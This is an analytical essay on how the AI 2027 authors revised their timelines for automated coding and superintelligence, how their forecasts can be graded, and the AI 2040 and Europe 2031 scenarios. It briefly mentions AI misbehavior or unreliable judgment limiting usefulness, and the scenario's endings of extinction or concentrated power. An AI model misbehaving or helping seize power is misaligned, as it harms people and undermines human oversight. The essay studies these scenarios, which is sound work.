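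**Time horizon.** The team still uses the method from the first version of its model. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, raised a new problem for it in November, using OpenAI and Google data on the work AI does inside those companies. He found that, at 80% success, the horizons estimated from benchmarks were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If the ratio of 33 stayed fixed, Kokotajlo's requirement of one year on METR's tests would correspond to about a week and a half of real company work. An AI that can do that much might be very useful, but it's hard to see a company preferring it to all its engineers. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than AI 2027 or METR's trend would predict.

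The three anchors gave similar dates for the Automated Coder. Kokotajlo had estimated the inputs before seeing the results, so the agreement struck him and made him slightly more confident. It is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be, because all three anchors depend on the same projection of effective compute, and an error in that projection would move all three dates in the same direction. For time horizon and revenue, the same person also chose both the growth rate and the level that would mark the Automated Coder's arrival. The authors acknowledged that they might have been subconsciously biased toward their existing views, and Lifland had looked at the results of the simple uplift calculation before choosing his inputs.

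Each author then adjusted the model's output by judgment:

| | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by | Main adjustments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 | One month earlier, because of AI 2027's pace so far |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 | Later, for unknown obstacles |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 | Later, for faults in the model and shortages of training data |

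Their early dates are within five months of each other, but their late dates are 40 years apart, so they disagree mainly about how likely a long delay is. Halstead, for example, thought the model was too confident. He lowered its probability of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%. Among other things, he suspected that unreliable judgment or misbehavior by AI systems could limit their usefulness even as their technical skills improved.

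The team also changed how the model simulates the period after the Automated Coder. In the earlier version, a new algorithm improved the company's AI immediately, although the company would first have to train a new model to use it. Adding this training time made very fast takeoffs less likely. Lifland and Halstead then adjusted toward faster takeoffs, because the model leaves out AI's contribution to designing and making chips.

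### November 2026: the speedup the model hadn't expected

Lifland and colleagues published their next update on 10 November, twelve weeks after the last and five days after METR's assessment of Anthropic. They wrote that they had hurried because the topic was urgent and that the modeling might contain errors, though they thought it very unlikely that any would change the main conclusions.

All the authors now thought that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI would arrive before 2028. The middle of that range, 50%, puts the median at the end of 2027, slightly earlier than Kokotajlo's median for AGI when AI 2027 came out.

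Most of the change came from their estimate that AI was speeding up all of Anthropic's progress by 1.7x, which the August model had given less than a 4% chance. Under Greenblatt's formula, Kokotajlo's August figure of 2x for coding uplift means a speedup of only about 1.1x for all progress, and even instant coding wouldn't raise that to 1.7x. If the 1.7x estimate is right, AI must also be helping with other parts of research, or companies must have reorganized their research around what AI does well.

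The team used six methods to turn the new speedup into a date for the Superhuman AI Researcher:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rate of improvement in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's published figures on how much of its research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speedup per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
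| Use a toy model by the researcher Tom Davidson | Some time in 2027 |
| Extend the speedups that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Run the AI Futures Model and keep only the runs that match the 1.7x | February 2027 |

The first and simplest method assumes that AI keeps improving at its recent rate without accelerating further. It still reaches the milestone in 2027, in July if the team treats the inputs as certain and in September if it allows for uncertainty in them. The third method gives December 2027 if the staff's reported speedups are accurate, and July if AI gave no meaningful help until a year ago, because the same speedup would then have developed faster. Davidson's model predicts superintelligence in about a year if AI can keep improving itself through better software alone.

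The sixth method is the most complicated and gives the earliest date. The team ran its unchanged August model many times with different inputs and kept only the runs in which the speedup in November 2026 matched 1.7x. In the median remaining run, AI already had the research taste of a median researcher at the company by September 2026. The team then also required a speedup of 1.2x in May 2026. This gave later dates, because in most of the remaining runs the speedup had grown faster than from 1.2x to 1.7x over those six months.

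The team did not adopt February 2027 as its forecast, and caution is justified because filtering treats the 1.7x as exact, although the bottom of METR's range implies a speedup from AI of only about 1.2x. When a noisy measurement contradicts a model, the best estimate usually lies between them, closer to whichever the forecaster trusts more. Filtering instead moves all the way to the measurement and assumes that the model is still right about everything that follows.

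Most of the six methods also share evidence, because they depend on METR's assessment of Anthropic or on data from Anthropic itself. Their agreement on 2027 therefore adds little support for METR's number. If the acceleration is smaller than METR estimated, or if AI caused less of it, several of the dates will move later.

### Why the August forecast missed

Lifland and colleagues considered two kinds of explanation, wrong input values and faults in the model's structure. One of their leading candidates was how the model treats coding just before the Automated Coder arrives. They called the analysis highly preliminary and came to no strong conclusions.

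The August post had already contained some warnings. Halstead noted that the team wasn't using research taste as an indicator, although early results from P-Zero Research suggested that Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on the group's research-taste tasks. Lifland and Halstead had used that work to make research taste improve faster in their versions of the model. Halstead also wrote that nobody had updated the model's data on inputs such as computing power since December, and that a rumored backlog of pretraining improvements might make progress in 2026 faster than the trend.

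The December 2025 change may also be part of the explanation. The new model gave later dates largely because it assumed less help from AI before coding was fully automated. Eleven months later, the team was most surprised by a measurement of that help. The largest revision in each direction therefore came from the same quantity, which is one of the hardest to measure.

The measurement could also be wrong, and Tadepalli's point about computing power for experiments would make the surprise smaller. He also objected to the step from a Superhuman AI Researcher to Top-Expert-Dominating AI. People who expect a long wait for superintelligence often argue that progress in fields other than AI research will depend on slow data collection. METR studied only AI's help with AI research, so its assessment contains no evidence about that. This objection doesn't affect the forecast for the Superhuman AI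 Researcher, but it makes the 35% to 65% range much less secure.

Other forecasters moved their dates in the same direction by different amounts. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Without a deliberate slowdown, he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He worried that some people were treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome, even though small differences in acceleration can move a date a long way. Cotra calculated that superintelligence would follow within a year if the acceleration compounded, and called this a naive extrapolation.

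### Responsive or unstable?

Forecasters should change their minds when they learn something, so making many revisions isn't a fault by itself. The AI 2027 authors usually published a reason for each change, most often a specific piece of evidence. They also moved their dates later when criticism and their own new model supported doing so, although AI 2027's title and publicity gave them an incentive to defend 2027.

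The authors changed their forecasts less than their medians suggest. Between December 2025 and August 2026, Lifland's median date for the full automation of coding moved about two and a half years, but the date by which he saw a 10% chance of it was mid-2027 in both forecasts (June 2027 in the second). In a distribution with a long tail, a small change in the probability of long delays can move the median by years.

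The November revision was different because it changed the early dates too. In August, Lifland gave the Automated Coder a 10% chance by June 2027 and a 50% chance by January 2030. A straight line between those points gives about 18% by the end of 2027. The Superhuman AI Researcher should have been less likely than that to arrive by then, but twelve weeks later he thought it more likely than not. Going from 18% to 50% requires evidence at least 4.5 times as likely if the milestone arrives in 2027 as otherwise.

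A rough test of whether a forecaster's probabilities move too much is to square each change in the probability of an event and add up the squares until the event happens or fails to. For a well-calibrated forecaster who starts at probability *p*, the total averages *p* × (1 − *p*), which is about 0.15 for a start of 18%. The November change alone contributed at least 0.10, and moving from 50% to a final answer will add about 0.25, so the total will probably be more than twice the average. A single question can exceed the average by chance, especially if something unlikely has happened, but a forecaster who did this on most questions would be overreacting or starting out too sure.

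The 4% figure suggests the second problem, overconfidence. An event correctly given a 4% chance still happens one time in 25, so one miss doesn't prove that the model was overconfident. But the model was less than a year old, and the miss was in the quantity that drives its later dates. In August, Kokotajlo had become slightly more confident because his methods agreed, and his 80% range for the Automated Coder was just over three years wide.

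If forecasters use all the available evidence each time, nobody should be able to predict whether their next revision will be earlier or later. In April, August and November, the authors moved their dates earlier. Three revisions in the same direction are weak evidence that they had missed something, but they fit Mowshowitz's complaint that people were making changes they should have made months before, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already described their internal pace. Cotra had the same trouble. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) reviews the predictions for the year that she made on 14 January. By February, her forecasts for software engineering already seemed "much too conservative" to her.

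In November, Tadepalli made the opposite criticism, calling people's updates "suspiciously asymmetric". The AI Futures Project's own anchors give his complaint some support. Anthropic's revenue growth had fallen well below the fivefold to sevenfold rate that the team assumed in August, which would move the revenue-based date later, and OpenAI's internal task lengths were growing slowly. The November authors named METR's assessment, which covered one company, as the biggest single influence on their new dates.

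## What do authors do when events overtake the text or a number can no longer be checked?

The AI 2027 authors have revised their dates several times but left the published story unchanged. On the website, OpenBrain still builds a Superhuman Coder in March 2027, and programmers still give their agents instructions through Slack. The team has put its corrections in a note above the story, in separate gradings, on a forecasting website, in edits to its supplements, and in a new scenario, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published on 9 July 2026. Some of these make it much easier than others to find out later what the team predicted and when.

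### Notes, gradings and edits

On 22 November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a dated note on modes and medians to AI 2027 "to prevent misunderstandings", but it doesn't give the medians. It links to the team's "latest forecasts". On a copy of the page from July 2026 or later, that link leads to the forecasts of 26 January 2026, so somebody must have changed it after the date on the note. By July the link was out of date again, because in April Kokotajlo had moved his Automated Coder date about a year and a half earlier. A reader who followed it would have found the old date.

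Grading a prediction in a separate post leaves the original unchanged and puts the verdict beside the reasoning. The July 2026 note on the February grading also left the old text in place, so readers can see both the 65% and the newer 75%. But the note updates only the headline figure. Further down, the AI Futures Project still describes valuation as "well behind pace", although Lifland had said in May that it was roughly on schedule.

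The forecasting website gives the authors' current views, and each author's forecast has its own dated page. In November, Lifland and colleagues linked to Kokotajlo's August page to show how much his forecast had changed with the new evidence. The site is the best record of the dates, but it covers only AI milestones and the quantities that drive them. It doesn't show, for example, whether the team still expects China to merge its AI projects.

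Editing in place is the weakest method. When the AI Futures Project changed what its forecasts assume about deliberate slowdowns, it edited its supplementary materials to match and disclosed the edits in its August post. Someone who opens only the edited supplements can't tell that they used to imply something else.

| What the authors do | What readers can still check | What readers lose |
|---|---|---|
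| Add a dated note to the story | The full original text | Figures that the note leaves out; links go out of date |
| Publish grades separately | The prediction, the verdict and the reasons | A current verdict on each prediction, unless the authors regrade them all |
| Keep forecasts on a model website | Each author's dates at each revision | The politics, money and events of the story |
| Edit a supplement | The current position | The earlier wording |
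| Write a new scenario | The old scenario, if it stays online | A direct comparison, because the new story starts from different assumptions |

The State of AI Report has a stricter rule. It publishes about ten forecasts a year, never changes their wording, and grades them in the next report. This is easy with short predictions that expire after a year. It is harder with a scenario, because an author who learns in 2026 that events are behind its schedule also has reason to doubt every date in 2027.

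### AI 2040: Plan A

AI 2040 is about 90 pages long, with more than a dozen supplements, and the team spent most of a year on it. In the story, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They put nearly all AI chips in data centers that both can inspect, and they jointly raise the permitted level of AI. Superintelligence arrives in 2040, but would have arrived in 2030 without the two governments' action.

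AI 2027 states that its goal is predictive accuracy and that the scenario is not a recommendation. The AI Futures Project calls AI 2040 "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction", but treats what follows from the deal as a prediction. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander explained that AI 2040 assumes America makes good choices, while other countries act in their own interests and cheat when it benefits them.

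Authors can also describe an old scenario differently when they publish a new one. The opening of AI 2040 says that AI 2027 predicted "either extinction or irreversible concentration of power", but the foreword to AI 2027 introduced its second ending as a more hopeful way that things could turn out. Both descriptions are defensible, since a small group ends up with great power in that ending, but a reader who knew only the later one would expect a bleaker scenario. The original text is still online, so anyone can compare them.

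Events overtook the background of AI 2040 within four months. In the November forecast update, every author expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, whereas in the scenario full automation would have come in 2030. Even in August, Kokotajlo expected full automation at least a year sooner than the scenario's date. The scenario's authors had written that they were uncertain how much time remained and needed one concrete timeline to tell a story.

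They had also written that AI companies would probably build smarter-than-human AI "within the next 1 to 10 years", which means between July 2027 and July 2036. This range has held up better because it includes the November forecast, but it is wide enough to include almost any other forecast the team has made.

The change affects the advice as well as the date, because a deal in 2029 would come too late to govern research that AI had automated in 2027. In November, Lifland and colleagues therefore called for the whole industry to pause first, with an international agreement to follow. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten had asked for an account of how the plan should change with the observed pace of progress.

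Some of the figures in AI 2040 can still be checked, but most depend on whether the deal happens:

| Claim in AI 2040 or its supplements | What it would take to check it |
|---|---|
| Congress passes an AI Transparency Act in 2027; AI is the top issue in the 2028 presidential race | Waiting |
| Data centers under construction cost twice the US military budget | Public spending data |
| The technology for inspecting data centers would take one to two years to develop | Somebody funding the work |
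| Superintelligence in 2030 if governments don't act | No deal and no other deliberate slowdown |
| Inspectors could locate 98.5% of existing chips | A deal, or a large trial |
| A yearly payment to every citizen of $25,000 in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035 | A deal |
| The world economy grows about 200-fold in the 2030s | A deal |

The first two rows come from the years before the deal, which SmarterX's *The 90-Page Plan to Delay Superintelligent AI Until 2040* treats as the part of the story most relevant to Americans now. These rows are the best near-term test of the scenario. The authors might not accept a failure there as a mistake, because the foreword classes the deal as a recommendation and its effects as predictions, and the years before the deal fall into neither category.

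A grader can never check the whole table, because the 2030 date for superintelligence applies only if the deal doesn't happen, and the $1.6 million figure for payments applies only if it does.

The economic figures can at least be compared with one another. Growth of 200-fold in ten years averages 70% a year. Rodriguez and Cox's summary of a podcast interview with Kokotajlo describes an economy that roughly doubles every year, which would make it about 1,000 times larger after ten years. The two figures are consistent only if growth is much slower in part of the decade. A footnote in the scenario gave the increase as "200x orders of magnitude", which would be a factor of 1 followed by 200 zeros, and a reader of the announcement pointed out that this couldn't be right.

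The day after publication, Thomas Larsen, the scenario's first-named author, called in *Plan A* for a large set of competing scenarios, some of them predictions and some plans (Larsen, 2026). This would also help graders. If several groups each worked out the effects of a different policy and a government adopted one of those policies, graders could check at least one set of predictions.

### How a number passes from one scenario to another

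*Europe 2031*, a different team's scenario about Europe's place in AI, starts from the AI Futures Project's estimate that the world's AI computing capacity will reach 435 GW by 2030. Dean's yearly estimates for AI 2027 stop in 2027, when the story has 60 GW worldwide. Reaching 435 GW by the end of 2030 takes three more years of growth at about 1.9x a year.

The Europe 2031 team lowered the figure to about 370 GW by 2031, which it described as in line with the AI Futures Project's forthcoming work. It expected a shortage of the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips to slow growth. As a check, it estimated that about 700 of these machines could in theory produce chips for 780 to 870 GW between 2026 and 2031. If half of that capacity went to AI, it would supply 390 to 430 GW, so 370 GW is possible.

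Europe 2031 lowers AI 2027's capacity forecast because of what its team expects to happen later, although the near-term evidence pointed against a reduction. Europe 2031 puts real capacity at about 30 GW at the start of 2026, while AI 2027's pages give 29 or 38 GW for some point in that year. The definitions may differ, but real capacity was at least not far behind the forecast.

The team said the compute forecast "does not presuppose" AI 2027's other predictions. That is mostly true of chip production, but Dean had raised the forecast efficiency of chips made in 2027 because AIs help design them in the story. Europe 2031 doesn't mention this.

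An error in the borrowed world total would also change Europe 2031's main result, Europe's share. The team did its own count of existing and announced European data centers and got almost 21 GW by 2031, which is 5.6% of 373 GW. If the world total were 250 GW, the same data centers would make up 8.4%, and Europe would appear to be gaining ground. The forecast that China's share will rise to 15% also comes from the AI Futures Project. Because the two scenarios share these numbers, both being right about computing power would be closer to one success than two.

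Borrowing a number can also expose a mistake in the original. AI 2027 gives China about 12% of the world's AI computing in mid-2026, measured in H100-equivalents, and in August the AI Futures Project still thought 12% reasonable. Europe 2031, using Epoch AI's data, puts China's share at 11.5% by electrical power but only around 5% in H100-equivalents, because Chinese chips do less work per watt. By that estimate, AI 2027's figure was more than double what it should have been.

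### How a number stops being checkable

Many of AI 2027's figures had a clear meaning in April 2025 but no longer do, or have turned out to be checkable only with information that outsiders don't have.

A prediction can become hard to check when AI models get too good for the test it was based on. By early 2026, METR's tasks were nearly too easy for the best models. Newer tests can't be used to check the old predictions, which were made before those tests existed. When the team listed the benchmarks it considered most important to follow in 2026, coding time horizon was the only one for which AI 2027 had a prediction.

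Some numbers can't be checked because companies keep them secret. The graders could only guess whether any company had matched AI 2027's training run of 10^27 FLOP, and in August they left out the computing budget of DeepCent, the story's Chinese company. Redaction also makes some later measurements hard to check. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, noted that the public version of METR's report on Anthropic leaves out the specific evidence for ruling out training computation as the cause of the acceleration.

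**The quantity becomes ambiguous.** Even with full disclosure, the size of a training run might be unclear, because companies now keep training a base model for months and a grader would have to decide which stages to count. In August the AI Futures Project replaced effective compute with the Epoch Capabilities Index as the default display on its model's website, partly because the idea of training compute as a single number that determines capability "seems increasingly fraught". The index can be extended with harder tests as old ones become too easy, but AI 2027 contains no predictions for it.

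**The measure can miss what the author meant.** The team's worst miss was on public attention to AI, and it may have chosen the wrong survey to measure this, as it suspected. For example, if a survey asks people to name the country's most important problem, the results could stay flat while many people moved AI from tenth place to third. But an author who changes the measure after seeing the result can nearly always find a more favorable one, so it is fairer to keep the original grade and add a second one beside it. A prediction's wording can also make it hard to grade. After AI had proved dozens of obscure theorems, *Hurtling through 2026* first judged that a prediction about AI and top mathematics journals had clearly failed, then found the case more ambiguous on a closer look.

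**The starting value is uncertain.** The low grade for research speedup came mostly from the team's starting estimate, made before METR published its first trial of AI coding tools. A reply to a reader under the February grading explained this and added, "We really wish we had better estimates of uplift." Lifland told Second Thoughts that he wasn't sure how best to handle the changed estimate in the calculation.

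Kokotajlo and colleagues invented a fictional company, OpenBrain, to avoid singling out a real one. A grader therefore has to choose a real company to compare it with, and the 2026 revenue grade changes depending on whether that is OpenAI or Anthropic. Grading is even harder when different companies lead on different measures, because combining the highest revenue, the largest data center and the best coding score from three companies produces an OpenBrain stronger than any of them.

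The problem of a fictional company name is the easiest of these to prevent. The authors could have kept the name and added a footnote saying they would grade each figure against, for example, whichever company had the highest revenue at the time. There is no similar fix for secrecy unless companies publish more.

### Forecasting only the fastest case

Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project has forecast only what would happen if AI moved "as fast as is technically feasible". The team thought this more informative than guessing how likely various slowdowns were. There is a good case for this, because a single date that mixes technical difficulty with politics is hard to interpret, and a government deciding whether to act needs to know what happens if it doesn't.

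When a forecast is conditional on no slowdown, a slowdown makes grading it lopsided. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 70% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 on that condition, and a slowdown begins in spring 2027. If the milestone still arrives by December, the forecast was right, since the milestone would have come at least as early without the slowdown. If it doesn't arrive, the forecaster can blame the slowdown, and nobody can prove otherwise.

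Over many forecasts this adds up. Take 100 forecasts of 70%, all from a perfectly calibrated forecaster, and let slowdowns affect half of them:

| | No slowdown | Slowdown | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milestone arrives on time (hit) | 35 | 15 | 50 |
| Milestone is late, no excuse (miss) | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Milestone is late, no verdict | 0 | 35 | 35 |

The forecaster scores 50 hits out of 65, or 77%, which is higher than 70% forecasts should score. Throwing out every forecast that a slowdown affected, including the 15 hits, would remove this bias but might create another. Governments are more likely to step in when AI is moving fast, so the discarded forecasts would include many early dates that were about to prove right.

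A grader also needs to know what counts as a slowdown. The August condition, read literally, is never met, because companies always spend some time on safety tests that they could skip. In November, Lifland and colleagues used a looser wording, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown", which doesn't define "substantial". A six-week delay before a release probably isn't substantial, and a year's ban on large training runs certainly is. A company that keeps its best model for internal use and slows its next one is somewhere in between. The team could reduce later disputes by writing down now which events would void the forecast and who decides.

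The authors are also campaigning for a slowdown. If they succeed, their forecasts will be impossible to grade, which they would surely consider worthwhile. Critics might then call the danger imaginary, and the authors would have no observed date to cite in response.

The team has a tool for estimating what a slowdown prevented. While working on AI 2040, it changed its model to simulate the training of the leading company's AI explicitly, partly to predict the effect of cutting the computing power available for AI development. After a real slowdown, the team could run the model without the cut to estimate when the milestone would have arrived. But that date would come from the model, which had failed to foresee the speedup of November 2026. Measurements taken before the slowdown began would be better evidence. If research speedup and benchmark scores had been rising as forecast until the day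 a pause started, that would support the forecast up to that day, but not its later dates.

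## Does being on schedule so far support the rest of the story?

In August 2026 the AI 2027 team judged that the world was moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. Nearly all the predictions it graded were for 2025 and 2026, but the scenario is famous for later events, in which AIs take over AI research and become superintelligent within a year. A good record on the early predictions supports the later ones only to the extent that the same causes drive both.

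### Kokotajlo's argument

In the AI Futures Project's August update, Kokotajlo described a way to forecast from a scenario:

1. Write a detailed, concrete account of how the future will go.
2. Wait.
3. Check whether events are roughly on track or heading somewhere else. If they are on track, estimate how fast they are moving compared with the account.
4. Make the rest of the forecast that much faster or slower.

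He thought events were moving at about 75% of the pace in AI 2027, which would put the Automated Coder in mid-2027. This extrapolation led him to move his own forecast earlier by only one month, so he gave it little weight compared with his model.

The third step requires judging whether events are still following the story before measuring their pace. China didn't merge its AI projects in mid-2026 as it does in the story, but the team considered the story on track. Kokotajlo didn't say how many such misses would mean that events were heading somewhere else. A grader can reasonably ignore the missed merger when estimating when the Automated Coder will arrive, since that doesn't depend on China, but the merger matters for the arms race that follows.

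The fourth step is to assume that the pace of 2025 and 2026 will continue. That is reasonable for the Automated Coder, which is only months away at that pace and depends on trends already under way. It is much less reasonable for the takeoff. Kokotajlo and colleagues extended straight lines through 2026, then used their judgment to bend them upward because they expected AI to speed up its own development. Accurate figures for 2026 support the straight lines but don't test how far the team should have bent them.

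The team also produced the two sets of figures differently. In the AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland said that the team did much of the computing forecast early and copied its results into the story. The timelines and takeoff forecasts came later, by which time moving the takeoff to 2028 would have meant a lot of rewriting. The team used them partly to space out the milestones, but mainly to explain the reasoning behind a story it had already written.

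On the Limitless Podcast, Kokotajlo explained one of the takeoff figures, a 25x speedup of AI research once a Superhuman AI Researcher exists. One method began with a poll asking researchers at AI companies how much slower their work would go with less computing power. The team reasoned that AIs thinking 30 times as fast as people are like a company running 30 times as fast with a thirtieth of the chips, so it reduced the 30x by the slowdown from the poll. It then combined the result with another method's and lowered the final figure to be cautious. Greenblatt's formula gives only 30^0.55, or about 6.5x, for the extra thinking speed, before counting better ideas or additional copies. Chip counts and revenue from 2026 can't show which number is closer.

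The date is also very sensitive to acceleration, as Mowshowitz warned. AI's contribution to research grows 16-fold in a year if it doubles every three months, but eightfold if it doubles every four. After the first three months the two cases differ by only 19%, too little to show up in the available estimates of research speedup.

### Rival views that expect the same 2026

Steve Newman, whose article led to the exchange about the 17% grade, argued that competing views of AI lead to much the same predictions until "strong AGI" arrives. He compared an "explosive" view, like AI 2027's, with one he called "it's complicated", in which AI struggles with messy real-world work and people adopt it slowly.

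Newman had first written that the two views "do not diverge" before that point. Lifland objected that, if so, nobody could learn anything before then about which was right, although much of Newman's article weighed evidence for and against them. Newman agreed that he had overstated this and added the word "much". Lifland expected a good deal of evidence before strong AGI, but thought interpreting it would take care and specially designed experiments. He worried that people wouldn't change their minds because no single result would look decisive.

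The best support for Newman is Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which three of AI 2027's authors wrote in 2025 with Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay "AI as Normal Technology" argues that AI will change the world gradually, as electricity and the internet did. The article grew out of a workshop that July, where people from both sides spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and found none. On the podcast, Kokotajlo asked Narayanan where Narayanan's story would depart from AI 2027. Narayanan answered that the world of 2027 would look more or less like 2025. Kokotajlo said he expected that too, because in his own story the changes stay inside AI companies until 2028.

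An invented example shows how this limits the support that being on schedule in 2026 gives the rest of the story. A reader gives each of three views a starting probability, then estimates how likely each view made it that AI 2027 would be roughly on schedule by now. The last column shows the updated probabilities, calculated by multiplying the first two columns and rescaling the results to add up to 100%.

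| View | Starting probability | Chance of an on-schedule 2026 | Probability afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI progress stalls | 30% | 10% | 7% |
| AI changes the world gradually | 45% | 50% | 56% |
| AI improves itself explosively | 25% | 60% | 37% |

The explosive view gains 12 points and the gradual view gains 11, both at the expense of the stall. The odds between the explosive and gradual views barely change, from 0.56:1 to 0.67:1.

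People who expected slow progress did badly. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, recalled a 2022 tournament in which forecasters with excellent records gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI reached that score in July 2025. Williams remains skeptical of imminent superintelligence but thinks the best skeptical arguments now concern only the speed and scale of the change.

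### One story or two?

A commenter on Newman's article described AI 2027 as two stories. In the first, AI gets steadily better at benchmarks. In the second, it takes over most office work in a short time, and recursive self-improvement works like a switch that solves every remaining problem. On this view, being right about the first story is no evidence for the second.

The AI 2027 team addressed this in Asterisk, though not in reply to the commenter. They expect progress to be continuous but to accelerate rapidly around the time AIs automate AI research. The table uses the scenario's figures to show how sharp that acceleration is. It lists AI's gain, which is the speedup of algorithmic progress minus 1, and the dates are approximate.

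| Period in the story | Gain at start and end | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| Early to late 2026 | 0.5 to 0.9 | About 10 months |
| Late 2026 to March 2027 | 0.9 to 3 | About 2 months |
| March to mid-2027 | 3 to 9 | About 2 months |
| Mid-2027 to December 2027 | 9 to 1,999 | About 3 weeks |

The commenter was right about the shape of the story. The curve has no gap, but it bends sharply at the turn of the year, almost exactly where the grades end.

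Some evidence suggests that the bend is real. For one of their forecasts, Lifland and colleagues assumed that AI was speeding up Anthropic's overall progress 1.2x in May 2026 and 1.7x in November. On those figures, the gain rose from 0.2 to 0.7 in six months, doubling every 3.3 months. That is much faster than the story's rate for 2026 and closer to its rate for early 2027. But the May gain is so small that a slight error in it would change the result a lot. If the May speedup was 1.3x, the doubling time becomes nearly five months. Critics dispute the November figure too.

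The commenter also doubted that AIs that do well on benchmarks could handle the untidy parts of people's jobs. AI 2027 requires AIs to do this in AI research, but not across the economy in 2027. Lifland told Newman that everyone agrees full automation takes more than coding. People disagree about whether AIs that can code will soon acquire the other skills, either because their coding ability carries over or because they help build AIs that have those skills.

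### From AI research to every other field

Even an AI that does all AI research might not cause an explosion. Davidson therefore separates two conclusions that readers drew from METR's assessment of Anthropic: that full automation of AI research will come sooner, and that progress will keep accelerating once it does. He thinks the evidence for the first is strong and the evidence for the second is moderate. The second depends on a loop with three stages:

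- Better AI supplies more research labor.
- More labor increases the total research effort, unless a shortage of chips for experiments holds it back.
- More effort produces better AI.

Without more chips, progress accelerates only if each improvement in AI leads to a bigger one. Suppose a 10% improvement in AI supplies 15% more labor, 1% more labor adds 0.55% to research effort, and 1% more effort improves the AI by 0.9%. The first 10% improvement then leads to another of 15 × 0.55 × 0.9 = 7.4%, then one of 5.5%, and the improvements keep shrinking, adding up to about 39%. If the same 10% supplied 25% more labor, the next improvements would be 12.4% and 15.3%, and progress would accelerate.

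Davidson concluded that the first stage is much stronger than he had thought, and the second and third slightly stronger. The labor that AI supplies had grown quickly, while capability scores rose by only about two years' worth of normal progress. He also noted that anyone who doubts AI caused the faster progress needs another explanation, and if that explanation is that ideas were easier to find, the third stage is stronger. Skeptics can avoid that conclusion by arguing that hiring or computing power for experiments also grew faster, as Tadepalli does for computing power. Davidson still thought an explosion might or might not happen, and that the supply of chips for experiments could cap the speedup at several times today's pace.

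Tadepalli's other objection is that METR's report has no bearing on the next step, from a Superhuman AI Researcher to Top-Expert-Dominating AI. In the AI Futures Project's model, the second milestone is further along the same path, so faster AI research brings both nearer. Skeptics reject that link. An AI could be the best in the world at designing training runs, for example, and still need years of data to learn which treatment plans patients follow. Tadepalli finds such a bottleneck plausible but said he hadn't thought about it enough to join the debate. His argument is about the evidence and doesn't show that the step is hard.

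Kokotajlo had already defended the step on the Limitless Podcast. He said a superintelligence would still have to learn from real-world data and deal with physical bottlenecks, but it would need less data than people do and get through the bottlenecks faster. He also said that in many fields a few people work several times as fast as a good professional. With such a long tail of ability, he argued, it would be a strange coincidence if the limit of what is possible were just above the best person so far.

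Narayanan answered that most work is more like writing than chess. Machines can far surpass people at chess because people are limited there by computing ability, whereas at writing they are limited by what they know about the world and by disagreement over what is good. He also argued that one very fast surgeon doesn't make a hospital much faster, because surgery is only part of what a hospital does. The AI Futures Project's written reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, rejects their thesis that AI progress has strict "speed limits".

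Neither side's argument uses the scenario's results for 2025 and 2026. The team's forecasts of the takeoff don't rely on them much either. For example, Halstead adjusted his model's takeoff by hand in AI Futures Project's August update. He gave the takeoff in each simulation a maximum length of two, five or ten years, or no maximum, with equal probability. In a quarter of simulations he also set a minimum of six months, in case research has slow steps that the model doesn't include.

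### The cost of detail

A second objection is to exactness itself. The conjunction rule of probability states that two things can't be more likely to happen together than either is to happen at all:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B if A happens) ≤ P(A)

Here is an example with three events from AI 2027 and invented probabilities:

| Event | Chance, if the events above it happen | Chance that everything so far happens |
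|---|---|---|
| A company builds a Superhuman Coder by the end of 2027 | 40% | 40% |
| China steals the company's best model | 30% | 12% |
| Officials and company leaders vote on whether to slow down | 20% | 2.4% |

Someone could therefore think that AI 2027's plot is very unlikely but its main technical claim is quite likely. For the same reason, critics can achieve only so much by attacking the plot. Even a proof that China couldn't steal the model would leave the technical claim's 40% probability unchanged.

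People often get this rule wrong, as Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in a 1983 paper. In one test, 85% of students thought that Linda, a fictional woman with a history of political activism, was more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. In an experiment closer to scenario writing, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting conference in 1982, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and such a break. The typical answers were 0.14% for the break and 0.47% for the break with the invasion, although the first includes every case of the second.

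Each analyst saw only one version, so nobody contradicted themselves. The invasion made a break seem more likely because it gave a reason for one. A scenario gives reasons for every event in it. Lifland told AXRP that the team chose to write a scenario partly because a story feels more real and pressing than an abstract argument. He also said that vague claims are more likely to be true. The team added a second ending partly because it feared that a single ending would make it look more confident than it was.

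A story can also give a reader good reason to think an outcome more likely, by showing a route to it that the reader had overlooked. The analysts who read about Poland may have thought of a danger that the others missed. The reader then has to raise the estimate for the outcome happening by any route, and keep it at least as high as the estimate for the story's route.

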